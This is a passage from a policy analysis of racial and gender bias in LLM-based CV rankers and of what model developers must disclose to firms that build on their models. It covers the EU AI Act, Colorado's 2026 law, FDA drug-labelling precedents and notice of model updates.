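Gao, Jiang and Yan tested models from eight developers and found racial gaps ranging from 2.1 points in favour of white-sounding names to 3.0 in favour of Black-sounding ones. On gender, Claude 3 Haiku favoured women by 5.8 points, while Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no significant gap. A firm can therefore sometimes avoid a fault by switching models. But it should not choose from a published table, because the models in this test answered "yes" or "no" to a short profile, and Karvonen and Marks found that several models that looked neutral in a simple test became biased once the prompt described an employer.

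Models from different suppliers may also share the same bias. Four of the five models in the Japanese experiment significantly favoured women before any correction, and every model released since 2024 that showed a significant racial gap in Gao, Jiang and Yan's test favoured Black-sounding names. The researchers suspect that developers now train their models in similar ways after the initial training on text. If so, switching suppliers would change the size of the bias more than its direction.

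Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, warn that when a few suppliers control an input, one failure can spread to everyone who depends on it. They mapped relationships between about 9,700 organisations, starting from 36 model providers, but the public documents they used do not include private contracts.

A failure of this sort happened in 2026. According to an October article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. A ranker that depended on either model would have stopped working for nineteen days, longer than some vacancies stay open. A backup, which Article 15 suggests, is sensible protection if the firm has already tested the second model. The firm would also have to rank everyone for an open vacancy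 again, because two models' scores are not comparable.

### Running an open-weight model

A firm that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own or rented servers can keep the same version for as long as it likes. It can also make a repair that is not available through an API.

Karvonen and Marks tried such a repair on the four open-weight models whose prompts had failed. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. The researchers ran many descriptions of people through a model, averaged the activations for each of two groups, such as men and women, and subtracted one average from the other. After rescaling, the difference gives a direction u, of length one, along which the activations register gender. They also computed b, the midpoint between the two groups along that direction. While the model read a CV, they replaced each activation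 v with

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

where v·u measures how far v lies along u. The formula moves every applicant to the midpoint and leaves the rest of the activation alone. They did the same for race, at every layer and for every token.

The gaps in interview rates fell below 2.5 points in every case and usually below one. The edit also worked on CVs that signalled race only through the applicant's college, even though the researchers had found the direction using other texts. Scores on a broad multiple-choice exam dropped by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model.

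The edit does not change the model's weights, but only whoever runs the model can make it. A developer could therefore apply it for its API customers, who cannot make it themselves because of how developers sell access. Karvonen and Marks tested only race (Black and white) and gender (male and female). The recruitment firm could use its own matched pairs to look for a career-gap direction, but that would be new research.

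Using open weights also means running and securing servers and hiring someone who understands the model's internals, which a firm of a dozen people may not want to do. Punzi and colleagues report that companies choose closed models because these models tend to perform better, because companies consider them more reliable, and because of market pressure to adopt the latest technology. An open-weight model is no fairer than a rented one if the firm doesn't fix the fault. Among Gao, Jiang and Yan's newer models, Llama 3.1 8B, which anyone can download, had the largest racial gap.

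### Taking the ranker off the market

Withdrawing the ranker eliminates its faults, and the law may require the software firm to do so, although the Supreme Court would not require withdrawal of Mutual in *Bartlett*. But withdrawal does not necessarily leave applicants better off, because employers would go back to reading CVs, and recruiters discriminate too. In an American experiment with more than 83,000 applications, which Keita and colleagues cite, distinctively Black names lowered the employer contact rate by 2.1 percentage points. Employers may also lose a better way of choosing. *Better Together* (2025) reports two experiments in which finalists chosen with information from AI interviews passed the final interview about 20 percentage points more often than finalists chosen from CVs. An AI interview is a different product from a CV ranker, so the firm would need its own comparison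 before relying on that figure.

Whether the firm has to withdraw depends on the fault. It can deal with a penalty for career gaps, because it knows what triggers the penalty and can delete the trigger without losing too much. The same goes for hidden text, lost pages and false statements that a trusted document would correct. The firm can limit random errors by running the model repeatedly and giving a recruiter time to disagree. It can manage sudden changes in the model as long as the old version or a tested substitute is available.

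A bias triggered by an applicant's whole way of writing is harder to fix. The firm cannot remove the writing without removing the evidence about the applicant, a prompt that works for one vacancy may fail on the next employer's, and reviewers may simply follow the ranking. Fine-tuning or another supplier might help, and the firm should try both. If the penalty to these applicants still exceeds the limit in its risk file, the firm should stop selling rankings. Failures that are too rare for tests to reveal but too harmful to accept even once pose a similar problem, though they are less likely in a CV ranker than in a tool that sets insulin doses.

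Instead of withdrawing the whole product, the firm can switch off the scores and keep selling the part that extracts jobs, dates and qualifications, at whatever price employers will pay.

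## What model developers must disclose and what reaches the firms that depend on them

The recruitment-software firm found the model's penalty for career gaps because someone there thought to test for it. The firm cannot learn by testing which texts the model was trained on, which faults the developer has already found, or when the next version will arrive. It depends on the developer for those facts, and both the EU and Colorado have written rules on what developers must disclose.

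### Two files on the same model

Article 53 of the AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, although developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. A developer must write two files. It keeps the longer one, described in Annex XI, to provide to the AI Office and national authorities on request. Under Article 53(1)(b), it must make the shorter one, described in Annex XII, available to companies that intend to build the model into an AI system, so those companies can read it before choosing a supplier.

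| Information about the model | Annex XII, for the software firm | Annex XI, for the authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks, acceptable use policy, licence | Yes | Yes |
| Architecture and number of weights | Yes | Yes |
| Longest input the model accepts | Yes | No |
| Type and origin of the training data, and how the developer curated it | Yes | Yes |
| Amount of data, and how the developer obtained and selected it | No | Yes |
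| Methods for detecting bias in the data | No | Yes |
| Main design choices, the reasons for them, and what the model optimises for | No | Yes |
| Computing power and energy used in training | No | Yes |
| Evaluation results | No | Yes, in most detail for models that pose systemic risk |

Annex XII is a subset of Annex XI, apart from a few practical details that only an integrator needs. The likely reason is trade secrecy, since officials must keep what they receive confidential, while a software firm may also rent models from the developer's competitors or become a competitor itself.

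Annex IV of the Act requires the firm to write a technical file on the ranker, covering the system's main design choices, the reasons for them and, where relevant, the training methods and data. The developer has documented the same facts about the model, but it must disclose them to the authorities, not to the firm. Punzi and colleagues turned Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into a checklist of questions for a firm in this position. They warn that the firm will struggle to collect the evidence before and after launch, and that the employer's oversight will suffer as a result.

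Annex XII is only a minimum, however. Article 53(1)(b) also requires documentation that gives the firm "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enables it to comply with the Act. Suppose the developer's own tests had shown that the model marks down people with career breaks. Annex XII does not list such a result, but a firm could argue that it cannot understand the model's limitations, or manage risk under Article 9, without it. The developer could reply that Article 53(1)(b) also protects its trade secrets. The firm has the stronger argument, because a test result is harder to defend as a secret than a training method, but a regulator or a court would have to agree.

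Neither annex requires the developer to announce a new version, but the developer must keep the documentation up to date, which helps a firm that checks it regularly. Article 53(1)(d) separately requires the developer to publish a summary of the training content. The Commission's template for this summary includes a list of the web domains from which the developer scraped the most text, so the firm might discover that a large jobs site was among them, but it would not know what the model had learned there.

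The voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published in July 2025, adds some detail. Its Model Documentation Form combines the two files and marks who is entitled to see each item. Companies that sign the code's transparency chapter also promise to answer a customer's request for further necessary information within 14 days, barring exceptional circumstances. A small firm may find that promise more useful than the form, because it can ask specifically about career gaps. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so a firm that rents a model from either has to rely on the Act alone.

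### The agreement with the supplier

Article 25(4) goes further by requiring a written agreement between the software firm and the model's developer that covers the information, capabilities, technical access and other help the firm needs to comply fully with the Act. On a generous reading, this could cover everything missing from Annex XII, including test results and advance notice of updates.

The firm has little leverage to get such terms. A developer with many thousands of customers will offer its standard contract, which is a written agreement even if it specifies nothing useful. The Act's original text does not list breaches of Article 25 among those that carry fines of up to €15 million, so the penalty for an uncooperative supplier depends on national law. The software firm risks a fine of up to €15 million if its ranker is inadequate, whether or not its supplier helped.

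The AI Office may recommend template terms for these agreements, which would at least give a small firm something to propose to a large one. In June 2026 the office was still working on its guidelines for the value chain. The Commission has circulated template clauses for public bodies that buy AI, but they cover buying a finished system, not renting a model.

Article 25(2) requires a chatbot's original provider to cooperate with a personnel department that sets up the chatbot to score applicants. This includes giving reasonably expected technical access and helping with the conformity assessment, unless the provider has clearly ruled out high-risk uses. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid customers from automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as employment without human review. That probably falls short of a clear exclusion, because a scoring tool can be high-risk under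 the Act even when a recruiter reviews every score. But a provider can avoid the duty by wording its exclusion more strictly.

### Colorado repeals its first law

Colorado's first AI law would have given deploying firms much the same problem as the AI Act. Senate Bill 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, would have required developers and deployers of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and deployers to run risk-management programmes and assess the impact of their tools. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), Polis complained when he signed the bill that it created a "complex compliance regime", and he later set up a working group to revise it. The legislature postponed its start to June 2026.

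In April 2026 Elon Musk's xAI, a model developer, asked a federal court to block the Colorado AI Act. xAI claimed, among other things, that the law burdened interstate commerce, was unconstitutionally vague and violated the Equal Protection Clause, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The US Justice Department moved to join the case on 24 April, also citing equal protection.

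Legislators then replaced the law within two weeks. The Senate received the new bill on 1 May, the House passed it 57 to 6, and the Senate gave final approval 34 to 1 (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). Polis signed it on 14 May. The old law was "never implemented", according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026), so nobody knows how an employer would have assessed the impact of a model whose developer had disclosed little about it.

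### What the new law requires developers to tell

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. It drops the duties to manage risk and relies on documents and notices instead. It applies to automated decision-making technology, meaning software that uses personal data to produce output that helps decide something about a person. The software is "covered" if it materially influences a consequential decision in a listed field, such as employment. A CV ranker qualifies because the act lists ranking as a form of influence. The firm that sells the ranker is a developer, and the employer that uses it is a deployer.

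A developer must make several things available to each deployer:

- the intended uses of the technology and its known harmful or inappropriate uses
- the categories of data used in training, so far as the developer knows them
- its known limitations and risks
- instructions for use, monitoring and human review
- whatever else the deployer reasonably needs for its own notices to the public

If the developer withholds any of this last kind of information, it has to tell the deployer so.

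Unlike Article 53, the act also requires notice of material updates, including new versions and changes to a model's weights that the developer knows, or reasonably should know, are likely to affect its performance in its intended use. The developer may put the details in public release notes if it alerts each deployer directly. Notice is due "within a reasonable time", which could mean after the change. An employer would then learn that a different model had ranked last week's applicants, but too late to help them.

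These duties may not bind the company that trained the model. Under the act, the maker of a component is a developer only if the component is designed, marketed, documented, contracted or otherwise intended for use in covered technology. The maker is exempt if someone else builds the component into such technology without the maker's "actual knowledge". The documentation duty applies only where the developer marketed, configured, sold or licensed the technology for consequential decisions. A company that advertises its general-purpose model for writing emails and summarising documents can therefore argue that it owes nothing to anyone who uses the model to rank CVs.

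The software firm can solve part of this problem by telling the developer in writing what it is building, so that the developer cannot claim ignorance. A contract that names recruitment as a permitted use would be stronger, because it would also meet the requirement that the component be intended for such a tool. Developers have no obvious reason to agree to that clause, but one that wants recruitment firms' business may have to. That commercial pressure is the act's best chance of getting information from model developers.

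A covered developer owes its documents to "each deployer", here the employer, and the act does not mention a company in between. Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft that the attorney general issued in August, adds the role of "midstream developer" for a company that builds another company's covered technology into its own product. A midstream developer must reasonably obtain the upstream developer's documentation and pass it on to customers that configure the product further. The draft's example is a company that sells applications built on third-party language models.

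Byte Back (2026), a blog by lawyers at Husch Blackwell, points out that this role appears nowhere in the statute. The draft makes the firm in the middle responsible for getting the documents but does not require the model's developer to provide them. The firm needs to obtain them only "to the extent possible", so it complies if it asks and gets nothing. The draft also cites the wrong section of the act for these documents, the one on notices to consumers.

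Under the act, a developer may withhold information only if it is a trade secret or the law protects it from disclosure, and must state its legal authority for withholding it. A developer that relies on a trade secret must still supply enough information in another form to satisfy the act. The EU's Annex XII has no such requirement. Adding one would make it much harder for a developer to justify a simple refusal to disclose.

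### What the rejected applicant hears

If the ranker contributes to an applicant's rejection, the employer has 30 days to explain in plain language what it decided and what part the tool played. It must also tell the applicant how to get further information, including the tool's name, version and developer and the sources of the personal data it used. The employer must provide this further information only to the extent that the developer supplies it.

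This is the closest either legal system comes to a rule that a firm only has to pass on what it knows. It is fair to an employer whose supplier is silent, but it gives the employer less reason to press for an answer, much as excusing unknown faults gives a firm less reason to test for them.

In October the attorney general moved the other way with a revised draft of the rules. It would require employers and other deployers to name their data sources and would presume that they know their vendors' sources, according to Crenshaw (2026) in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, objects that tracing every source through several suppliers may be impossible and that the statute requires only types, categories and sources. He would limit the duty to whoever supplied the information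 directly.

The objection is weak for a CV ranker's data on applicants, which comes mostly from the CVs themselves. It is stronger for a lender whose vendor buys data from brokers. The presumption is also hard to reconcile with a statute that excuses a deployer for information it never received, and a court might strike it down for that reason.

Under the August draft, an employer would also have to state the specific principal reasons for an adverse decision, disclose any score, and identify the personal data behind it. An applicant ranked 140th would learn her score, but she could learn the reasons for it only if someone knew them. The software firm could supply the reasons if fixed rules turned extracted facts into the score. If the language model did the scoring, the firm could offer only an explanation generated by the model, which may be unrelated to how it produced the score.

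California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day, but many employers will fall outside them. Zweifel-Keegan explains that the rules apply only when a tool substantially replaces human judgement, and only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as roughly $28 million in annual revenue. Colorado has no minimum size, so even a firm of a dozen people must comply there.

### Sharing the blame in Colorado

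The new act gives a rejected applicant no new right to sue, but if she sues for discrimination under existing state law, courts must divide responsibility among developers and deployers according to their relative fault. A developer is liable only if the tool materially influenced the decision and the deployer used it in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed or contracted for. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) described the same principle in the governor's earlier proposal, under which the developer is responsible when the tool is used as designed and the deployer is responsible if it modifies the tool or uses it for another purpose.

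Suppose a court awards the applicant $50,000 and puts 60 per cent of the fault on the model's developer, 30 per cent on the software firm and 10 per cent on the employer. Under the act, each company owes only its own share, unless existing law already makes it liable for the whole sum. If the software firm is bankrupt, she may lose $15,000. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, by contrast, the patient injured by a faulty insulin app can claim full compensation from whichever company is still solvent.

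If the model's developer falls outside the act because it did not know about the ranker, the court would probably divide all the fault between the software firm and the employer. A letter telling the developer about the ranker might therefore help the software firm more in court than any reply would.

The act also voids any contract term that makes one party cover the other party's liability for its own part in unlawful discrimination, so a developer cannot use its standard terms to make the software firm's customers pay for the developer's share. The ban does not apply if the developer never intended the tool for such decisions and has met its documentation duties. It is unclear whether the ban protects the software firm in its own contract with the model's developer. The ban covers contracts between a "developer" and a "deployer", and the act counts both firms as developers. But it also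 covers any contract for the use of automated technology in consequential decisions, which may be broad enough to include that contract.

### Rules that nobody may enforce in January

On 27 April, the federal court hearing xAI's case approved an agreement between the company and the state that limits enforcement of Colorado's 2024 law and any replacement passed in the same session (U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, 2026). The attorney general may not begin enforcement over any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction.

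The deadline for that request is unclear. xAI has 28 days to file after the final adoption of rules under the 2024 law "or any legislation that may replace or amend" it. Davis Wright Tremaine counted from the day the new act became law, which gives 11 June. The wording could equally mean 28 days after the final rules for the new act, which would put the deadline in early 2027. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported on 8 October that enforcement was still suspended, which fits the second reading. If the suspension lasts into the new year, an employer that sends no notices in January will break the law without risking a penalty.

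Even without the truce, enforcement would be light at first. Only the attorney general can enforce the documentation and notice duties. Until 2030 he must normally give a company 60 days to fix a violation, unless it was knowing or repeated. His office has promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations", a phrase Crenshaw wants the office to define. The legislature gave the department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 40% of one employee's time.

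The attorney general held a hearing on the rules on 26 October and must adopt final ones by 1 January. The act's main duties apply from that date even if the rules are late. According to Ogletree Deakins (2026), an employment-law firm, one open question was how to split the duties when a vendor runs the tool on the employer's behalf.

### Model cards for hospitals

American hospitals had a stronger right to information than the EU or Colorado has created. From January 2025, a federal rule issued in early 2024 required vendors of certified health-record software to show users 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool the vendor supplied. These included whether the tool used race, sex or age as an input, how well its training data represented different patients, and how often the vendor would update and recheck it. For some attributes, such as external testing, the vendor could record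 that no information was available.

A list like this would have been far more useful than Annex XII in the case of the CV ranker. It required the vendor to disclose information about performance and fairness, which Annex XII leaves out, and to do so in the software, where a doctor could see it. Hospitals had had these model cards for less than a year when the federal health department proposed to stop requiring them. That proposal led to the cuts of October 2026.

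### What actually arrives

The most systematic evidence on disclosure comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile. They score the largest developers on 100 questions about what each has made public, from the sources of its training data to how people use its models. In the December 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Developers disclosed least about training data, computing power and what happened after release.

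The researchers had changed many of the questions and added companies, so part of the fall reflects a harder test. The index counts only public information, and a large customer may get more under a confidentiality agreement. The software firm, which rents its model on standard terms, probably gets little beyond what is public. IBM's score suggests that developers withhold most of the missing information by commercial choice, since a company can publish nearly all of it and stay in business.

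Interviews suggest that firms further down the chain rarely get the missing information by asking for it. Agathe Balayn and colleagues interviewed 71 people who build or use language-model products for a 2025 study. They found that reliance was often poorly matched to what people knew, either because they understood little of the supply chain or because the other party held the power. Chauvin and colleagues got no details when they asked hosting companies about changes to their models. They asked as researchers rather than paying customers, but a small customer is unlikely to fare much better.

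Contracts give the firm little protection. Lilian Edwards and colleagues read the terms of a range of generative AI services in early 2023 and found that the providers presented themselves as neutral platforms and left users responsible for much of the legal risk. TermScout, a company that analyses contracts, reported in 2025 that 88 per cent of AI vendors capped their own liability, while 38 per cent capped the customer's. Both studies looked mainly at standard terms. Large buyers negotiate better ones in private, but a firm that turns over €2 million a year is unlikely to be able to.

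This evidence suggests that developers disclose less than their customers need when disclosure is voluntary, but it does not measure what Article 53 has achieved. The Commission could not enforce the article until August 2026, and the studies do not count how many firms asked for an Annex XII file and received a useful one.

### How well generic drug labels kept up

Drug labelling shows that even a simple disclosure rule can go wrong. Under the duty of sameness, a generic drug maker only has to copy a public document, the brand's label. In 2013 Jon Duke, Jeff Friedlin and Xiaochun Li used software to compare the safety information on thousands of American prescription labels. For more than two-thirds of the drugs, the generic labels differed from the brand's. Most of the differences were small, but for 9 per cent of the drugs they involved more than ten side effects. Some labels were out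 of date or incomplete, and a few carried information about another drug.

Those drug makers could have found the correct text on a government website. The software firm has no official text to copy, its supplier's documentation may require a login, and the model can change without notice. AI firms are unlikely to be better at passing warnings along than drug makers were.

Drug labels also show what happens when the original manufacturer leaves the market. In 2013 Public Citizen, a consumer group, counted 434 drugs sold in the United States only as generics. It also found that, over a little more than five years, 53 drugs had acquired a black box warning after generic versions went on sale. That is more than one would expect if new information about old drugs seldom appears, as the Supreme Court majority suggested in *Mensing*. Once the brand-name maker has left, nobody with the power to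 strengthen the label has much commercial reason to look for such information.

Companies may go on running copies of an open-weight model for years after its developer has stopped testing it or answering questions, whereas a model rented through an API becomes unavailable when its developer retires it. Article 53 exempts developers from both files if they release a model's weights under a free and open-source licence, unless the model poses systemic risk. A recruitment firm that moves its ranker to such a model so that it can keep one version indefinitely may give up its right to the Annex XII file.

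## Information-sharing rules that would close the gap

Some people would divide the duties between the model's developer and the firm that deploys it. They accept that the recruitment-software firm should answer for its ranker, as long as the developer is required to give the firm the information it needs but cannot get itself.

The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), a guide for companies, assigns each company the tasks for which it has much better information or capability than the others. The developer runs the tests that need the training data or direct access to the model, and gives its customers further information as they need it. The customers use that information, ask for what is missing and manage the risks of their own products. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that firms building on a general-purpose model depend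 on the developer's assurances about how the model behaves.

Few people would object to sharing information in principle. They disagree about who sends what, how soon, and what happens when nobody replies. American drug regulators spent years on the same details.

### How the FDA tried to keep drug labels current

Under its 2007 power, the FDA can require a company to change a label when new safety information emerges. FDA's *Safety Labeling Change Orders* describes the procedure. The agency writes to the company, which has 30 days to submit new wording or explain why the label should stay as it is. If they disagree, they have 30 days to discuss it, and the FDA can issue an order within 15 days after that. An order could come about 75 days after the letter, or later if the agency extends the discussion. The FDA lists 70 orders between July 2008 and March 2026, only six of them since the start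 of 2018, probably because most companies agree to the change without one.

According to the FDA's *Safety Labeling Changes* (2025), a draft guide for companies, the agency's power to require these changes covers a generic maker only if the brand-name drug is no longer on sale. When a risk affects several companies' products, the FDA plans to write to all of them on the same day. Each letter describes the risk, proposes new wording, and identifies the source of the evidence unless the source is another company's confidential information.

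Brand-name makers leave the market often enough for the exception to matter. RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, reported an FDA estimate that makers had discontinued or withdrawn 1,170 of about 5,600 brand-name drugs with generic copies, for reasons unrelated to safety or effectiveness. A 2020 law, in the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, also lets the FDA order generic makers to update an old label after the brand-name drug's approval has ended. But the agency may not select a drug for such an update solely because of new safety information.

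If the European Commission's AI Office had a similar power, it could require a developer to add a specific warning to its documentation, and on the same day it could write to the companies that build on the model. If the developer had abandoned an open-weight model, the order would have to go to the companies still running it. But the office would first have to learn of the fault. The drug timetable is also slow for software, since a ranker that handles 50,000 CVs a year would process about 10,000 of them in 75 days.

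After *Mensing*, Public Citizen petitioned the FDA to let generic makers strengthen their own warnings, and in November 2013 the agency proposed a rule in the Federal Register to allow this. A generic maker with new evidence of a danger could have changed its label as soon as it applied to the FDA. At the same time, it would have had to send the brand-name maker the new wording and the evidence, with patients' personal details removed. The FDA would have listed the pending change on a public web page with email alerts, and other manufacturers could have commented. Once the agency approved a change to the brand-name label, every generic maker would have had 30 days to adopt it. If the FDA rejected the warning, the generic maker would have had to go back to its old label.

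The FDA gave evidence that the problem was common. The median safety-related label change it made in 2010 came 11 years after the drug's approval, by which time generics are often on sale.

The software firm can already warn its own customers without anyone's permission, which is half of what the FDA proposed. It lacks the other half, a way to share its evidence with everyone else. A firm that found the career-gap penalty would send its paired CVs to the developer, and a public page would list the report, the model version and the developer's answer. Other companies using that version could read about the fault within a day, before anyone had settled whether the report was right.

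The trade associations for brand-name and generic drug makers jointly opposed the FDA's plan. Their alternative, Expedited Agency Review, dominated a public meeting on 27 March 2015, according to Goodwin's *FDA Holds Public Hearing On Proposed Label Change Rule* (2015). Under the proposal, as described in Gaffney's *Pharmaceutical Trade Groups Propose Overhaul of Drug Safety Update System* (2015), any manufacturer could ask the FDA for a fast review of a possible danger. The agency would collect safety data from every maker of the drug and from its own database on tens of millions of anonymised patients. If it decided the label had to change, it would send all the makers the final wording within 15 days, and they would have 30 days to adopt it.

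Every label would then have matched, and the FDA, the one body that held all the data, would have made the decision. Gaffney doubted that the agency had the staff to make every such decision. He also noted that the plan would probably protect brand-name makers from lawsuits, because they could no longer add a warning without the agency.

This would be the least suitable of the three designs for AI. The AI Office would have to judge faults in hundreds of different products, and a developer might retire the model before the office decided. A developer that had to wait for the office before warning anyone would also gain the defence that the generic makers used in *Mensing*.

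The FDA withdrew its proposal on 14 December 2018. Its *Withdrawal of Proposed Rule on Supplemental Applications Proposing Labeling Changes* (2018) lists critics' objections that generic makers usually lack the data to judge a new danger, that several versions of one label would confuse doctors, and that the cost might drive companies out of the market. The agency concluded that its resources would do more good elsewhere.

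The objection about data applies at least as strongly to the software firm, which sees only its own tests and complaints. But that is a reason to send the evidence to the developer, which can check it, and the 2013 proposal would have required such sharing. The objection about conflicting labels hardly applies to AI, because products built on the same model have no common label.

### Passing information along the chain of contracts

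*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan for AI. Schnurr, a professor of information systems at the University of Regensburg, wrote the June 2026 paper for CERRE on the written agreements that Article 25(4) of the AI Act requires. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that supported or contributed to the series it belongs to, but they are not responsible for its contents. Microsoft sells access to other companies' models, so it has an interest in how far a supplier's duties reach.

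Under Schnurr's minimum standard, a supplier must give a firm whatever the firm needs for compliance and cannot reasonably obtain on its own. The developer would therefore not have to measure the ranker's accuracy for the recruitment firm, but it would have to disclose the results of its own tests.

If the firm rents the model through a cloud host and has no contract with the developer, information could go directly from the developer to the firm, as the wording of Article 25(4) suggests. Or it could follow the contracts, with the firm asking the host and the host asking the developer. Schnurr prefers the second route because a firm cannot sign an agreement with a supplier it has never dealt with and may not be able to identify. He admits that Article 25(4) largely does not specify what the developer owes the host.

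Sending questions through the host takes time. If the host and the developer each take 14 days to answer, the firm waits four weeks, and the answer may lose information at each step. That is tolerable for a question about training data, but not for a warning that the model has begun to ignore the second page of CVs. A sensible rule would send questions through the host but require the developer to publish urgent warnings where any customer's customer can subscribe to them.

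Schnurr also distinguishes between "push", when the supplier sends information unasked, and "pull", when the customer requests it. Push suits information that the customer doesn't know exists, such as a coming update, while pull suits questions that the supplier cannot predict, such as how the model reads Dutch school qualifications. He wants agreements to provide for both.

Schnurr would have the developer share information differently depending on how sensitive it is. The developer could publish general facts, such as the model's purpose, always stating which version they describe. It could share test results privately under a confidentiality agreement, and show its most sensitive material, such as how it obtained its data, only to a regulator or a trusted private auditor. Schnurr concedes that Article 25(4) doesn't currently let a supplier satisfy its duty by informing a regulator instead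 of the firm.

His limits on requests protect suppliers from broad or speculative questions. A firm may request only what it needs to meet a specific obligation under the Act, and no more than the state of the art supports. The more a component shapes the system's risks, the more the firm may ask about it. The recruitment firm could ask a great deal because the rented model does the scoring, while a firm that used the same model only to translate its help pages could ask for very little.

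### Who should tell the firm what

Schnurr lists information that suppliers might share for several of the Act's requirements, but he sets no deadlines and leaves Article 13, on transparency to employers, for later work. The table below adds deadlines and a transparency row. The 14-day deadline comes from the EU's voluntary code of practice, and the 15-day deadline from the rule for reporting serious and unexpected drug reactions.

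| Duty | What the firm can find out itself | What only the developer knows | Who sends what, and when | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | How the ranker treats the details it thought to vary, such as career gaps | Faults its own tests found, and what it did about them | Developer: known risks and the scope of its tests before the firm signs; answers to specific questions within 14 days | Public for general risks, confidential for test results |
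| Accuracy (Article 15) | The error rate on its own labelled CVs | Coming changes to the model; attacks that work against it | Developer: notice of each new version, then at least three months with both versions running; security fixes as soon as they are ready | Email and public page; confidential for attacks |
| Transparency (Article 13) | The ranker's purpose, accuracy and faults in its own tests | What the training data covers; limitations found only in its own tests | Developer: facts the firm can copy into its instructions, before the sale and whenever they change | Public; a regulator or auditor for trade secrets |
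| Monitoring after sale (Article 72) | Employers' complaints; sudden changes in its saved test answers | Whether other products have the same fault | Firm: evidence of a suspected fault. Developer: a version number with every answer, and a warning to all customers within 15 days of confirming a fault | The API itself; direct email |
| Serious incidents (Article 73) | What happened to the applicants; its own logs | Logs on its servers; incidents in other products | Developer: relevant logs and a named contact on request, without delay; any fix or recall at once | Confidential, with a copy to the authority |

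### Notice before the model changes

Developers already give some notice when they retire a model, but customers cannot rely on it. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, examined the terms and documentation of five model developers and one host in October 2026. OpenAI and Mistral stated a minimum of six months for their main models, and Anthropic stated 60 days. Together AI, the host, gave two to three weeks, and Google stated no minimum for its stable versions. No contract guaranteed a stable model, and the companies could edit the pages that contained these promises. In the two cases where Facchini could compare the stated minimum with the actual notice, OpenAI and Mistral each gave about three months instead of six. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI gave no reason in this case.

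Two cases are few, but they show that three months is commercially possible. That would probably be enough for the recruitment firm, which can run the 610 saved CVs through the new version in a day, though the changes that follow might take several weeks. The two versions have to overlap for most of the notice period, because the firm can't test the new version without access to it. An overlap also lets an employer finish a vacancy on the version that ranked its first applicants. *Silent Updates* (2026) sets out a checklist for assessing developers' disclosures, which covers the length of notice, the overlap, and whether the developer repeats its safety tests after an update and publishes the new results.

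Facchini's experiment shows why the firm has to retest the whole task. Models from five developers decided whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university. In all 16 runs over 13 months, the models invested more in founders from elite universities, but the size and form of the preference changed. DeepSeek's 2025 model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and its successor funded them 34 points more often. Among founders who received money, however, the gap in the amount fell from about €30,000 to €9,000. An investor checking only the amounts would have concluded that the new model was fairer.

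Providers can change a model's answers without changing its weights. OpenAI states that it changes its server configuration a few times a year and that this can alter the answers. Anthropic promises that its fixed versions will stay the same, but the promise does not cover its infrastructure, safety filters or default settings. Facchini found that one OpenAI model, called by the same name a year later, showed a different pattern of bias, but could not establish the cause.

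Firms would soon stop reading emails about every server adjustment. A version number in each answer, which Facchini recommends, would work better, provided it also changed whenever the developer altered the filters or configuration. The firm's software could then start a test automatically when the number changed. For an urgent security fix, the developer could change the model first and notify customers the same day.

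Notice also works only if someone acts on it. *When the Model Retires* (2026), a study of open-source applications, cites research in which Java programmers largely ignored warnings that a function was about to disappear. It also found that in some cases, after a model was retired, the application caught the error and displayed it as if it were the model's answer. A CV ranker that treated a failed call as a score of zero would put the affected applicants at the bottom of the list, and the employer would see nothing odd. The firm therefore needs its own duty to test before the retirement date and to stop ranking when a call fails.

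### Warnings that begin with another customer

In the earlier example of 400 products built on one model, suppose that 40 of the firms test for the career-gap penalty and find it. Those firms can filter it out or switch models, and each may email the developer about it. The penalty still causes €3,000 of harm a year in each of the other 360 products, or €1.08 million in total.

The FDA's letters are a good template for a remedy. The firm would send the developer its paired CVs, the model's version number and the dates. The developer would try to reproduce the penalty and tell the firm whether it had succeeded. If it had, the developer would write to every customer using that version on the same day, describing the fault without naming the firm that reported it. Each customer could then test its own product for that one fault, which is much less work than searching for unknown faults. Customers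 whose use was unaffected, such as a company that used the model to summarise meetings, could ignore the notice.

The developer might ignore the report. The FDA's 2013 plan would have shown pending warnings on a public page before the agency ruled on them. A similar page for AI faults would put some pressure on developers to answer, but it would also carry mistaken reports, some of them from competitors. Requiring test cases that the developer can run, and showing the developer's reply beside each report, would limit the damage from mistaken reports.

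### The recruitment firm with the rules in place

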